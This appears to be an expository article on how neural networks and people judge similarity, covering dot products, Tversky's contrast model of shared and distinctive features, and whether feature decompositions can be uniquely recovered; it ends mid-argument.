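# Shared and distinctive features in the similarity judgements of neural networks, and whether they can be uniquely recovered

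## What it means for a network to judge similarity

An artificial neural network is a chain of numerical operations, or layers, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. Much of that work is comparison. An image classifier compares a photograph with a learned pattern for each class, and a search system that runs on a language model compares a query with thousands of stored documents. Each comparison produces a single number, a similarity score. Psychologists have long asked how people judge two animals to be alike, including which properties the animals share, which belong to only one of them, and how much each property counts. Researchers now ask the same about neural networks. Many incompatible accounts of the shared and distinctive properties can fit the same scores equally well, so choosing among them requires further assumptions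 or measurements.

### Vectors and scores

At each layer, the network computes a vector, or list of numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier still common in studies of human and machine vision, produces 4,096 numbers per photograph at its next-to-last layer. A vector that summarises a whole passage of text is usually called an embedding. The individual numbers in a vector rarely have an obvious meaning, but two vectors are easy to compare.

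The standard comparison is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

The dot product of x = (1, 2, 2) and z = (2, 1, 2) is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Doubling x to (2, 4, 4) doubles the score to 16, although the vector still points in the same direction. Cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, removes this effect of length by dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The original x and z both have length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, and scaling x up doesn't change it.

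For text embeddings, the choice between the two measures often matters little in practice because their scores correlate strongly, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) notes. But under the dot product, an object can be more similar to something else than to itself. For example, x scores 9 with itself and 18 with 2x. Both measures are symmetric, so x resembles z exactly as much as z resembles x. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements are not symmetric.

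### Three things under one name

The word "judgement" comes from experiments in which a person looks at two things and reports how alike they seem. No part of a network makes such a report, and researchers use the word in three different senses.

In one sense, a network judges similarity when it computes a comparison on the way to its output. The last layer of a classifier typically holds one learned vector w_c for each class c. The score of class c for an input x is the dot product x · w_c, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, read each learned vector as a prototype, a stand-in for its class that the layer compares with each input. They extend this reading to much of modern deep learning. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other words in a text, takes the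 dot product of a "query" vector for one word with "key" vectors for the others and normalises the results into weights. In all these cases, changing the result of the comparison may change the output. Calling w_c a prototype is still an interpretation, because training adjusts w_c to make the classifications correct and doesn't require it to resemble a typical member of its class.

A researcher can also compute a different kind of similarity from the network's representations afterwards. The researcher picks a layer, a set of inputs and a measure, and fills in a table, called the similarity matrix, with the similarity of every pair of inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the entry for inputs i and j as S_ij = s(R_i, R_j), where R_i is the representation of input i and s is the chosen measure.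 For 1,854 objects, the matrix contains about 1.7 million distinct pairs. The network need not have computed any of these similarities itself. A classifier, for example, processes photographs one at a time and doesn't compare them with each other.

The table of dot products between a network's representations can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose we multiply the same entry of every representation by ten and divide the matching weights in the next linear layer by ten. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but that entry now contributes a hundred times as much to every dot product. More generally, if the representations form the rows of a matrix R and the next layer computes RW, then replacing R with RA and W with A⁻¹W gives the same outputs for any invertible matrix A, while the table of dot products changes from RRᵀ to RAAᵀRᵀ.

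Klabunde and colleagues report a disagreement over whether a measure for comparing networks should treat R and RA as the same representation. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, since the next layer can undo the difference. Kornblith and colleagues replied that the difference affects training, and that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the rule absurdly counts all full-rank representations as equivalent. Their reply is a good reason to keep the similarity matrix. A trained network has one particular R, and its geometry is a fact about that network, even though the outputs alone cannot establish it.

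A network's similarity judgement can also be a choice that a researcher simulates from its representations. The best-known version uses the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, ran VGG-16 on 24,102 photographs of 1,854 objects. For each triplet of images, they computed the dot product of each pair's representations at the next-to-last layer, treated the pair with the highest dot product as the most similar, and recorded the third image as the odd one out. Doing this for 20 million triplets gave them data in the same form as the 4.7 million human choices they used for comparison. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses the same rule and scores a network by the share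 of triplets in which its simulated choice matches the human one.

Such choices make people and networks comparable, but they preserve only which of three scores is the largest, so scores of 24, 23 and 22 lead to the same answer as scores of 24, 10 and 3. The designers of VGG-16 built it to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and the choices come from combining the network with the dot product and the rule for picking the odd one out. An explanation of why this combination groups a violin with a guitar may therefore not explain why VGG-16 labels a photograph "violin".

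### Features and decompositions

A feature is a property that an input can have. Some accounts treat it as present or absent, others as an amount along a direction in the representation. Features that both objects in a pair have are shared (psychologists usually call them "common features"), and features that only one has are distinctive. For example, a robin and a bat share wings and flight, but feathers and a beak are distinctive of the robin, and fur is distinctive of the bat.

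Coded as ones and zeros in that order, the robin is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the bat (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Their dot product is 2, the number of shared features. Distinctive features add nothing to the dot product, because one of the two factors is always zero, but they lower the cosine, which divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths to give 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. Adding a red breast to the robin's features leaves the dot product at 2 but lowers the cosine to about 0.52. Each of these ordinary measures therefore fixes how much shared and distinctive features count. Tversky's contrast model, which subtracts weighted distinctive features from weighted shared ones, allows the weights to vary.

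A decomposition is a set of weighted features that reproduces given similarities. In the robin and bat example, we listed the features first and calculated the score from them. Research on networks mostly has to work in the other direction, starting with scores or representations and finding features that nobody has listed.

People want such decompositions for several practical reasons, the clearest of which is search. Opitz and colleagues point out that when a system returns a document as the closest match to a query, its operators may have to explain why, perhaps even in a legal setting if the field is sensitive. The score alone doesn't explain the match, because it can mix shared meaning with related topics or overlapping wording. They describe an alternative by Opitz and Frank, which trains separate blocks of the embedding to track separate aspects of meaning. "Two men are singing" and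 "Three men are singing" receive a similarity of 0.76, and the blocks show that agreement in concepts raises the score while disagreement in number lowers it. In classification, people similarly want to know what a photograph shares with the prototype of the winning class, and what it lacks that the runner-up would have required.

Comparing two networks raises the same need. Klabunde and colleagues stress that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and a single figure for the resemblance of two similarity matrices doesn't show where they differ. The same is true when one of the matrices comes from people. Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the human similarity matrix and that of VGG-16, a moderate agreement that could have many sources. After decomposing both sets of similarity judgements into dimensions, they found that the human dimensions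 mostly reflected what an object is or is for, while visual properties such as colour and shape had a much larger place in the network's. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

### Fitting, unique, and computed by the network

A similarity score can be decomposed in more than one way, so there may be no single decomposition to find. A score of 24 could be 12 + 12, from two features that contribute equally, or 24 + 0, from one feature alone. These decompositions differ in what they imply the inputs have in common, and the score isn't evidence for either. More data may help, because a decomposition has to reproduce the scores of every pair at once, but it may not be enough. Decompositions that reproduce exactly the same similarities or outputs are called equivalent. The central question is whether anything in the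 data, or in reasonable assumptions about the features, rules out all but one.

"All but one" needs a qualification. Suppose a decomposition writes the similarity of x and y as w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + …, where x_k is the amount of feature k in x and w_k is its weight. Reordering the features changes nothing of interest, and neither does rescaling them. For example, multiplying every amount of feature k by 10 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves its contribution to every pair unchanged. A decomposition is identifiable if the data determine it up to reordering and rescaling. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes this condition as f(x) = DPg(x) for any two solutions f and g and every input x, where the matrix P only reorders the features and the diagonal matrix D only rescales them.

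Weaker definitions of identifiability are too weak for comparing similarity judgements. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a "weak identifiability" under which two solutions may differ by a general matrix and an added constant. Such a solution can blend wings and fur into one feature. Blended features can still be used for prediction, but not to say what a robin and a bat share. The paper's strong version forbids blending but allows the added constant. Even that allows too much for similarity, because adding 1 to every amount of a feature changes the dot products and makes the feature present where it was absent.

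Decompositions can be held to three standards that are easily confused. Identifiability is one of them, and fit is the least demanding. The 70 dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extracted from the simulated choices of VGG-16 capture 84 per cent of the variance in the similarities between images. That is a good fit, but by itself it does not show whether another set of 70 dimensions would have fitted as well.

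A decomposition is unique only relative to the set of decompositions a researcher allows. For example, one researcher may forbid negative feature values, so that features can only add to a similarity, while another may require features to be uncorrelated and ordered by variance. Under suitable conditions, each gets a unique answer, but the two answers can differ. A uniqueness theorem doesn't establish that its constraint is true of the features being sought, so choosing between the answers requires a separate reason to think one of the constraints holds.

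The most demanding standard requires the decomposition to describe what the network computes. In one sense, this is trivial to meet. A classifier evaluates x · w_c by adding the products x₁w₁, x₂w₂ and so on, and that sum is a decomposition with one "feature" per entry. But the entries may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise. Wang and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activate single entries of a conventionally trained network and found both deer and aeroplanes among the images for one entry. People hope for recognisable features that also play the role in the network that the decomposition assigns them, so that changing one feature changes the output in the expected way and leaves the rest unchanged.

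Recognisable features can fail that test. Mueller and colleagues generated some 382,000 training sentences from an artificial grammar, so that they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each one. They trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models' representations of these sentences. These auxiliary networks rewrite a representation as a few active units, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. Judged by correlation, most latents responded to a single concept, though each concept was spread over about ten latents. The researchers then set the latent that best matched a concept to five times its maximum value and used a classifier on the model's final layer to measure how far each concept moved. For the simplest type of autoencoder on the larger model, the target concept moved on average only about a quarter as much as all values of the other concepts together.

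That ratio exaggerates the failure somewhat, because its denominator adds up small spillovers across many concept values, and the artificial sentences cover only four concepts. Even so, a latent can track one concept almost perfectly in the inputs and still disturb several when someone uses it to alter the output.

A network can also compute features that barely affect a similarity score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks trained to compute several features of the same input represent some more strongly than others, depending for instance on how complex a feature is or how early in training the network learned it. Many methods of analysis give priority to whatever varies most in the representation, so the paper warns that they may over- or underestimate how alike two systems are. As the tenfold rescaling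 described earlier shows, an entry with small values adds almost nothing to a dot product, yet a large weight in the following layer can make the output depend on it. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that the features that are easy to find do play an important causal role in what a model does. A decomposition may therefore be right about every feature it contains and still omit some that the network's behaviour depends on.

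## The contrast model of shared and distinctive features

The terms "shared features" and "distinctive features" come from research on people. In the 1970s, most psychologists who analysed similarity judgements represented objects as points in a space, with similar objects close together. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) doubted that this suits countries, faces or personalities, which people seem to describe by many qualitative properties rather than positions on a few scales. His contrast model computes similarity from sets of features. Doumbouya and colleagues later adapted it for neural networks.

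### The case against distance

A distance function d gives every pair of objects a number that obeys three axioms:

- Minimality: d(a,b) ≥ d(a,a) = 0
- Symmetry: d(a,b) = d(b,a)
- Triangle inequality: d(a,b) + d(b,c) ≥ d(a,c)

If dissimilarity is a distance, minimality requires that every object be equally similar to itself. But Tversky noted that people shown two identical stimuli answer "same" more reliably for some stimuli than for others. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as a different one more often than as itself.

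Tversky offered an example against the triangle inequality, based on one from William James. Jamaica resembles Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia seem hardly alike. He didn't count this as a refutation, because judgements mostly show only how pairs rank in similarity. Adding a large enough constant to every distance between two different objects makes the inequality true without changing that ranking.

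His main evidence concerns symmetry. He chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and checked the prominence with a separate group of students. When 69 students chose between two phrasings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of every pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first, according to Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* (1978). For example, the similarity of North Korea to China averaged about 14.2, while the similarity of China to North Korea averaged 13.1. The effect is statistically reliable but small, and several pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, showed the opposite difference.

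People also mistake some objects for others more often than the reverse, but researchers had usually attributed this to a bias towards particular answers. Tversky and Yoav Cohen therefore used a task in which the only answers were "same" and "different". Their 32 participants saw two block letters in quick succession, one of which, the standard, they knew in advance. In 19 of the pairs, one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F. Participants wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 per cent of trials when the fuller letter was the standard, and in 12.4 per cent when the simpler one was.

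A much larger set of Morse code confusions, which Ernst Rothkopf had collected from 598 people, is also asymmetric. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, 336 showed an asymmetry in one direction and 181 in the other. But the experiment did not designate either signal as the standard, and Tversky inferred which signal people compared with which from the asymmetry itself. The Morse data therefore confirm that asymmetry exists but do not test his explanation of it. He still regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

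### From axioms to a formula

In Tversky's theory, each object a has a set of features A. For two objects a and b, A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. The theory makes five assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity.

1. Matching: the similarity of a to b depends only on these three sets.
2. Monotonicity: adding shared features or removing distinctive ones increases similarity. If the features of block letters are their straight lines, E must be more similar to F than to I.
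3. Independence: if we hold one of the three sets fixed, the order in which the other two place the pairs doesn't depend on what the fixed set contains. Suppose that one pair of faces shares a round profile, another shares a sharp one, and the first pair is more similar when the second face of each pair has straight eyebrows that the first face lacks. Then it must also be more similar when those eyebrows are curved.
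4. Solvability: the collection of objects is rich enough to contain the intermediate cases that the proof needs.
5. Invariance: two steps in the amount of features that are equal when the features are shared are also equal when they are distinctive.

From these assumptions, Tversky proved that there is a similarity scale S that preserves the order of the pairs, and a non-negative measure f of sets of features, such that

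S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. The salience of an object a is f(A), the total measure of its features. Tversky listed intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and informational content among the things that raise it. In much of his analysis, he assumed that f is additive, so that the measure of the union of two non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures.

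The theorem takes the features as given. Tversky stressed that any test of the axioms is also a test of the researcher's choice of features, since independence may hold under one description of the objects and fail under another. He also thought that people first select the features relevant to the task from everything they know about an object, but his theory doesn't describe how they do this.

Different weights give different kinds of similarity. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0, only shared features count, as in the dot product of the robin and the bat and in additive clustering, a later method. With θ = 0 and α = β = 1, only distinctive features count. Tversky also described a ratio model, which divides f(A∩B) by f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A) to keep similarity between 0 and 1. With α = β = 1 in this model, the robin and the bat score 2/5, because they have five features between them and share two.

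Tversky tested whether features gathered independently could predict similarity. He asked 40 people to list the characteristics of 12 vehicles and 48 others to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The number of shared features correlated with the ratings at 0.68 and the number of distinctive features at −0.36, and the two combined correlated at 0.72. Taking into account how many people mentioned each feature raised this to 0.87. A method that derived the measures of the features from the similarity ratings reached 0.94, but the 0.87 is stronger evidence for the model because Tversky did not use the ratings to choose or measure the features.

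### Asymmetry and salience

Suppose that every feature has a measure of 1, that A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {2, 3, 4, 5}, and that θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The objects share features 2 and 3. Feature 1 is distinctive of a, and features 4 and 5 are distinctive of b.

S(a,b) = 2 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.0

S(b,a) = 2 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

The less salient object is more similar to the more salient one than the other way round. Subtracting one direction from the other shows why:

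S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)] = (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)]

The last step assumes that f is additive. Similarity is then symmetric if the objects are equally salient or if α = β. Tversky expected α = β when people judge how similar two things are to each other. When they judge how similar a is to b, he supposed they focus on a, the subject, and weight its distinctive features more, so α > β. Tversky and Gati give the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of the toy's features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features the toy lacks.

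The shared features cancel in the subtraction, so we can't infer what two objects have in common from the size of an asymmetry. We can't infer the weights from it either, because the difference of 0.4 in the example could come from α − β = 0.4 and a salience gap of 1, or from α − β = 0.2 and a gap of 2. Tversky could test his prediction only because he had measured the prominence of the countries separately.

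Eleanor Rosch had already found a related asymmetry around prototypes. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103", and when they placed one stimulus on a board where another was fixed, they put it closer if the fixed one was the prototype. She attributed this to the special role of prototypes in thought. Tversky's explanation is more general because it also implies asymmetry between two non-prototypes that differ in salience.

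### Measuring a feature by adding it

Lists of features correlate with similarity, but a feature that people mention may accompany others that they don't. Gati and Tversky (1984), in *Weighting common and distinctive features in perceptual and conceptual judgments*, avoided this problem by changing the objects. They took two stimuli p and q, such as schematic faces, and added a component x, such as glasses, to both or to only one. If s is the rated similarity, then the effect of x as a shared feature, C(x), and its effect as a distinctive feature, D(x), are

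C(x) = s(px, qx) − s(p, q)

D(x) = s(p, q) − s(px, q)

The relative weight of the component as a shared feature is W(x) = C(x)/(C(x) + D(x)). If the contrast model holds and f is additive, C(x) is θf(x) and D(x) is αf(x). The component's salience, f(x), then cancels, so W(x) = θ/(θ + α) depends only on the weights. A value above 0.5 means that the component matters more when both stimuli have it than when only one does.

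Gati and Tversky found that shared features affected similarity judgements more than distinctive features did when people compared verbal descriptions of people, meals and trips, but less when they compared drawings of faces and landscapes. When verbal descriptions replaced the pictures, shared features again had the larger effect.

Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, repeated the comparison and looked for the cause. They suspected that pictures are more cohesive than lists of facts, so they also compared complete dinners with collections of snacks, adding the same dishes to both. All ratings used a 20-point scale.

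| Stimuli | Average C | Average D | Median W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal descriptions of people | 6.50 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Drawings of landscapes and houses | 1.06 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| Dinners, described in words | 1.76 | 2.95 | 0.26 |
| Snacks, described in words | 3.59 | 1.32 | 0.77 |

The dinners gave results like those for pictures, although people read them as text. Conversely, mixing unrelated items into a row of pictures raised W from 0.57 to 0.79. Ritov and colleagues found no significant difference between simple geometric figures presented as drawings and the same figures described in words, although only 47 people took part. W therefore seems to depend more on how well the parts of a stimulus fit together than on whether it is a picture or a text. W also tends to be lower when the two stimuli are already very similar, as if people took the resemblance for granted and looked for differences.

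The experimenter changes one component of the stimuli, keeps the rest constant and observes how the judgement changes. This intervention gives much better evidence that the component matters than a correlation does. But the component must be separable, meaning that the experimenter can add it to either stimulus without altering or creating other features. Glasses on a schematic face come close to meeting this condition, but adding fur to a photograph of a robin would also hide the feathers and change the outline. Even with separable components, the results hold only for the setting in which they were measured. The same dish had a very different relative weight in a dinner and in a snack, so researchers cannot measure θ and α once and reuse them in other settings.

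### Distance with density

Asymmetry rules out distance alone as a model of similarity, but it doesn't rule out every model that uses a space. Carol Krumhansl (1978), in *Concerning the Applicability of Geometric Models to Similarity Data*, proposed that dissimilarity depends on both the distance between two objects and how crowded the space around each of them is. In her model, the dissimilarity of a to b is

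d(a,b) + uδ(a) + vδ(b)

where δ(a) is the density of other objects near a, and u and v are weights. Two objects at a given distance seem less alike in a crowded region, where telling neighbours apart requires finer distinctions.

Suppose that North Korea and China are 3 units apart, that their densities are 1 and 4, and that u = 0.6 and v = 0.2. The dissimilarity of North Korea to China is 3 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, and that of China to North Korea is 3 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 5.6. North Korea is therefore more similar to China than China is to North Korea, as Tversky's students judged. Minimality also fails in this model, since an object's dissimilarity to itself is (u + v)δ(a), which varies between objects. The triangle inequality still holds if u and v are not negative, because going through a third object only adds terms for that object's density.

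The asymmetry in Krumhansl's model equals (u − v)[δ(b) − δ(a)]. This has the same form as Tversky's (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)], with density in place of salience. Any pattern of asymmetries that fits one expression also fits the other, so a researcher cannot distinguish the models from asymmetries alone. Doing so requires a separate measure of salience or density, and even that may not help if salient objects tend to lie in dense regions.

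Component-adding gives some evidence for features. If glasses have their own axis in the space, adding the same glasses to two faces leaves the distance between them unchanged, and C should be zero. Ritov and colleagues instead found that adding a shared component to verbal descriptions raised their rated similarity by 6.5 points out of 20. Krumhansl's model can explain this only if the added component moves both descriptions into less crowded regions. This is possible, for instance if few people in the comparison set are naturalists, but it is an extra assumption that would need to be tested separately.

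### Features and weights that shift

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity explains almost nothing. Any two things share indefinitely many properties, so whoever calls them similar must also say in what respect, and that respect then provides the whole explanation. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity* (1993), took this challenge seriously because experiments had shown that people notice different features, and weight them differently, depending on the comparison.

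Some of that evidence came from Tversky, whose students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Tversky argued that features become more salient when they help to sort the objects at hand. People tended to group Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, and with Hungary when it included Norway. The effect also appeared when people ranked all the options, which makes it less likely that Norway simply took votes from Sweden. Krumhansl's model offers another explanation, since Norway makes the region around Sweden more crowded.

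The weights can also change with the question. Tversky and Gati asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and in the second group, 70 per cent chose the same pair. This makes sense if people know many shared and many distinctive features of the two Germanys, and give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

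Experiments by Medin and colleagues showed that a comparison can change which features an object has. They drew figures that people could read in two incompatible ways, such as a shape with either three or four prongs, and paired each with a figure that clearly had one of the two properties. When 24 students listed what each pair had in common and how it differed, they usually described the ambiguous figure in a way that agreed with its partner. On average, 15.75 descriptions per figure agreed with the partner and 4.86 fit the other reading. In another experiment, 63 students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they saw the two pairs separately, by 5.2 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. When all three words appeared together, sunset had the higher rating, by 6.4 to 5.1.

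If f may change with every comparison, the contrast model can fit almost anything, and two scores from the same person may not come from the same features. Medin and colleagues replied to Goodman that the changes follow rules, because comparing two things itself selects the respects that count. Ritov and colleagues similarly argued that the weights vary systematically with the task, the overall similarity of the stimuli and how well their parts fit together. The Austria experiment supports them, since Tversky had predicted the direction of the shift from how he expected people to group the countries. But if the model allows such shifts, we need to know the context before we can use it to predict a score.

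This particular problem doesn't arise in many neural networks. VGG-16 processes photographs one at a time, so the dot product of its representations of two photographs doesn't depend on a third. The odd-one-out choices that Mahner and colleagues simulated therefore cannot show a reversal like the one for Austria, and may differ from human choices in this way. A language model that reads two texts in a single input is more like a person in this respect, because its representation of the second text can depend on the first.

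### Deciding what corresponds to what

Before people can count shared features, they have to decide which parts of two objects correspond. If one person wears a striped shirt and another wears a plain shirt with striped trousers, it's unclear whether "striped" is a shared feature. A dot product fixes the correspondence in advance, because it only multiplies matching entries. People seem to work it out during the comparison. *Splitting the Differences* (Markman and Gentner, 1993) describes one scene in which a robot arm repairs a car and another in which a man repairs a robot arm. Someone who matches the two arms will notice that one is repairing something and the other is being repaired. Someone who matches the two repairers will notice that one is a robot and the other a man.

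Markman and Gentner divide differences into two kinds. An alignable difference is a feature that both objects have in different forms. For example, a police car takes suspects to a police station, and an ambulance takes injured people to hospital. A nonalignable difference has no counterpart in the other object, such as the weapons in the police car. To test whether this division matters, they asked 32 students to list the commonalities or the differences of 20 similar and 20 dissimilar word pairs, while 22 others rated how similar the pairs were.

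The students listed an average of 6.63 commonalities for similar pairs and 2.78 for dissimilar ones. They also listed more alignable differences for similar pairs (4.14 against 3.32), but far fewer nonalignable ones (0.62 against 2.07). Markman and Gentner took this as evidence against models that treat objects as sets of independent features, because they expected such models to predict few differences for pairs with many commonalities. But the contrast model allows a pair to have many common and many distinctive features, and Tversky's explanation of the two Germanys depends on this. The study's similarity ratings rose with commonalities and fell with both alignable and nonalignable differences, as the contrast model implies.

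A defender of feature sets can also count the common dimension as a feature. The police car and the ambulance then share the feature "carries people somewhere", and their destinations are distinctive features. Every alignable difference then comes with a shared feature, so the link between commonalities and alignable differences follows from this coding. But to code features this way, a researcher must already know which properties people match with each other, which the contrast model does not explain.

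## When different feature accounts give the same similarities

Tversky's theorem starts from known features, but a researcher who has only a table of similarities must find both the features and their weights, so many more solutions are possible. In *Clustering Using the Contrast Model*, Navarro and Lee (2001) repeat a warning by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie that a long enough list of features can fit any table perfectly. For example, each pair of objects could have a feature that only those two share, with a weight equal to their similarity. With 16 objects, this takes 120 features and explains nothing. Shorter lists are more informative, but different short lists can also produce the same similarities.

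### Four models

In the models below, x_k is 1 if object x has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. The product x_k y_k is therefore 1 only when x and y share the feature, and (x_k − y_k)² is 1 only when exactly one of them has it. Each feature has a positive weight w_k, and a constant c sets the baseline.

| Model | Similarity of x and y |
|---|---|
| Common features | c + Σ w_k x_k y_k |
| Distinctive features | c − ½ Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)² |
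| Weighted mixture | c + ρ Σ w_k x_k y_k − ½(1 − ρ) Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)² |
| Modified contrast model | c + Σ w_k x_k y_k over common features − ½ Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)² over distinctive features |

Shepard and Arabie introduced the common-features model in 1979. They called it additive clustering because each feature picks out a cluster of objects and the weights of the clusters add up. Frank Restle had proposed the distinctive-features model in 1959 as a distance between sets. The mixture of the two models, which Navarro and Lee fitted in 2001, is a symmetric version of Tversky's contrast model with θ = ρ and α = β = (1 − ρ)/2. A single number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two models for all features.

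A year later, Navarro and Lee dropped that restriction in *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations*. In their modified contrast model, each feature is either common, raising the similarity of objects that share it, or distinctive, lowering the similarity of objects that differ on it. Navarro (2002), in *Representing Stimulus Similarity*, gives gender as an example of a distinctive feature, because two people are less alike if their genders differ but not necessarily more alike if they match. Hair colour is a common feature on this view, because two blonde people look more alike, while a difference in hair colour matters less.

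The robin and the bat share two features and differ on three. With all weights at 1 and c at 0, they score 2 in the common-features model, −1.5 in the distinctive-features model, and 0.25 in the mixture with ρ = 0.5. In the modified model, they score 0.5 if wings and flight are common features and the other three are distinctive. These scores differ because we kept the features fixed. Much of the difference disappears if a researcher can choose the features to suit each model.

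### Salience as a bias

The contrast model itself has a second form. If f is additive, an object's salience is the sum of its shared and distinctive parts, so f(A−B) = f(A) − f(A∩B) and f(B−A) = f(B) − f(A∩B). Substituting these into Tversky's formula gives

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The new form is a symmetric score for the shared features minus a penalty for each object, with no separate term for distinctive features. Each object's penalty doesn't depend on what we compare it with. In the earlier example with θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the objects shared two features and had saliences of 3 and 4. The new form gives 1.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.0, as before.

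Eric Holman had proposed a model of this general form in 1979, the additive similarity and bias model. It adds a symmetric similarity to a bias for each of the two objects, then applies an increasing function, which can be any such function, to the sum. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries in similarity data reflect properties of individual objects. The biases could come from salience, density or a habit of giving one answer more often than another, and we can't determine which from the formula alone.

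If all objects have the same salience F, the penalties add up to the constant (α + β)F. Most similarity scales have an arbitrary zero, and the fitted models include a free constant, so we can't estimate (α + β)F from the data. Even if we know the features and their measures, we can then recover only the sum θ + α + β. For example, suppose every object has a salience of 4 and three pairs share 3, 2 and 1 features. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. With θ = 0 and α = β = ½, they are −1, −2 and −3, and adding 4 gives the same scores as before. We therefore can't tell from such data whether shared or distinctive features matter more. Gati and Tversky could separate the weights because adding a component to an object changes its salience.

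Equal salience is common in practice. Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, point out that it holds in standard hierarchical clustering, which sorts objects into nested groups and places them all at the same distance from the root of a tree. Researchers can therefore describe the same tree in terms of either shared or distinctive features. Something similar happens when a researcher scales a network's representations to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors x and y, x · x + y · y − 2x · y, then becomes 2 − 2x · y, so the distance and the dot product give the same ranking of pairs by similarity.

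### One distinction or two shared features

A distinctive feature can also turn into a pair of shared ones. Two objects must either agree on a feature, by both having it or both lacking it, or differ on it. For values of 0 and 1, this means that

x_k y_k + (1 − x_k)(1 − y_k) = 1 − (x_k − y_k)²

Multiplying by w/2 and rearranging gives

−½w(x_k − y_k)² = ½w x_k y_k + ½w(1 − x_k)(1 − y_k) − ½w

The left side is the contribution of one distinctive feature of weight w. The right side is a constant plus the contributions of two common features, the original and its complement, each of weight w/2. So "male versus female" as one distinctive feature gives the same similarities as "male" and "female" as two common features, provided the constant can change.

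Navarro found almost exactly this pattern in how people had sorted English kinship terms. After removing "cousin", which has no gender, Navarro fitted the common-features model to the remaining 14 terms. It produced one feature shared by the seven female terms (weight 0.223) and another shared by the seven male terms (weight 0.221). The distinctive-features model produced a single division by gender with a weight of 0.451, close to the sum of those two weights. The match isn't exact because the models' other features also differed.

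By the same algebra, a feature of weight w in the mixture equals a common feature of weight w(1 + ρ)/2, plus its complement as a common feature of weight w(1 − ρ)/2, plus a constant. With ρ = 0.7, sharing the feature adds 0.85w and sharing its absence adds 0.15w. The mixture can therefore give the two sides of a division equal weight only if ρ is 0 or it uses a second feature for the other side.

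The distinctive-features model also has a smaller ambiguity. Swapping a feature for its complement leaves every difference unchanged, so we can't determine from the similarities whether the feature is "male" or "female". Corter and Tversky met this problem when drawing their trees, and their program settled it with a rule chosen for convenience. All these ambiguities arise even when features are coded as ones and zeros, and ordinary vectors allow rotations as well.

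### Making every object equally salient

When the features are fixed, the common-features and distinctive-features models can rank the same pairs differently by similarity. Corter and Tversky illustrate this with faces that all have the same basic frame. In one pair, both faces have a beard, but one also has glasses and the other a moustache. In another pair, one face has a moustache and the other has nothing added. The bearded pair is more similar under the common-features model because its faces share more features, but less similar under the distinctive-features model because they differ in two features rather than one.

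But we can turn any common-features account into a distinctive-features account by giving each object a private feature, one that no other object has. Choose a number M at least as large as the greatest salience, and give the private feature of object a the weight M − f(A). Every object then has a total salience of M, and the shared features stay as they were. The distinctive features of two different objects now have a total measure of 2M − 2f(A∩B), so

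f(A∩B) = M − ½ × (total measure of the distinctive features)

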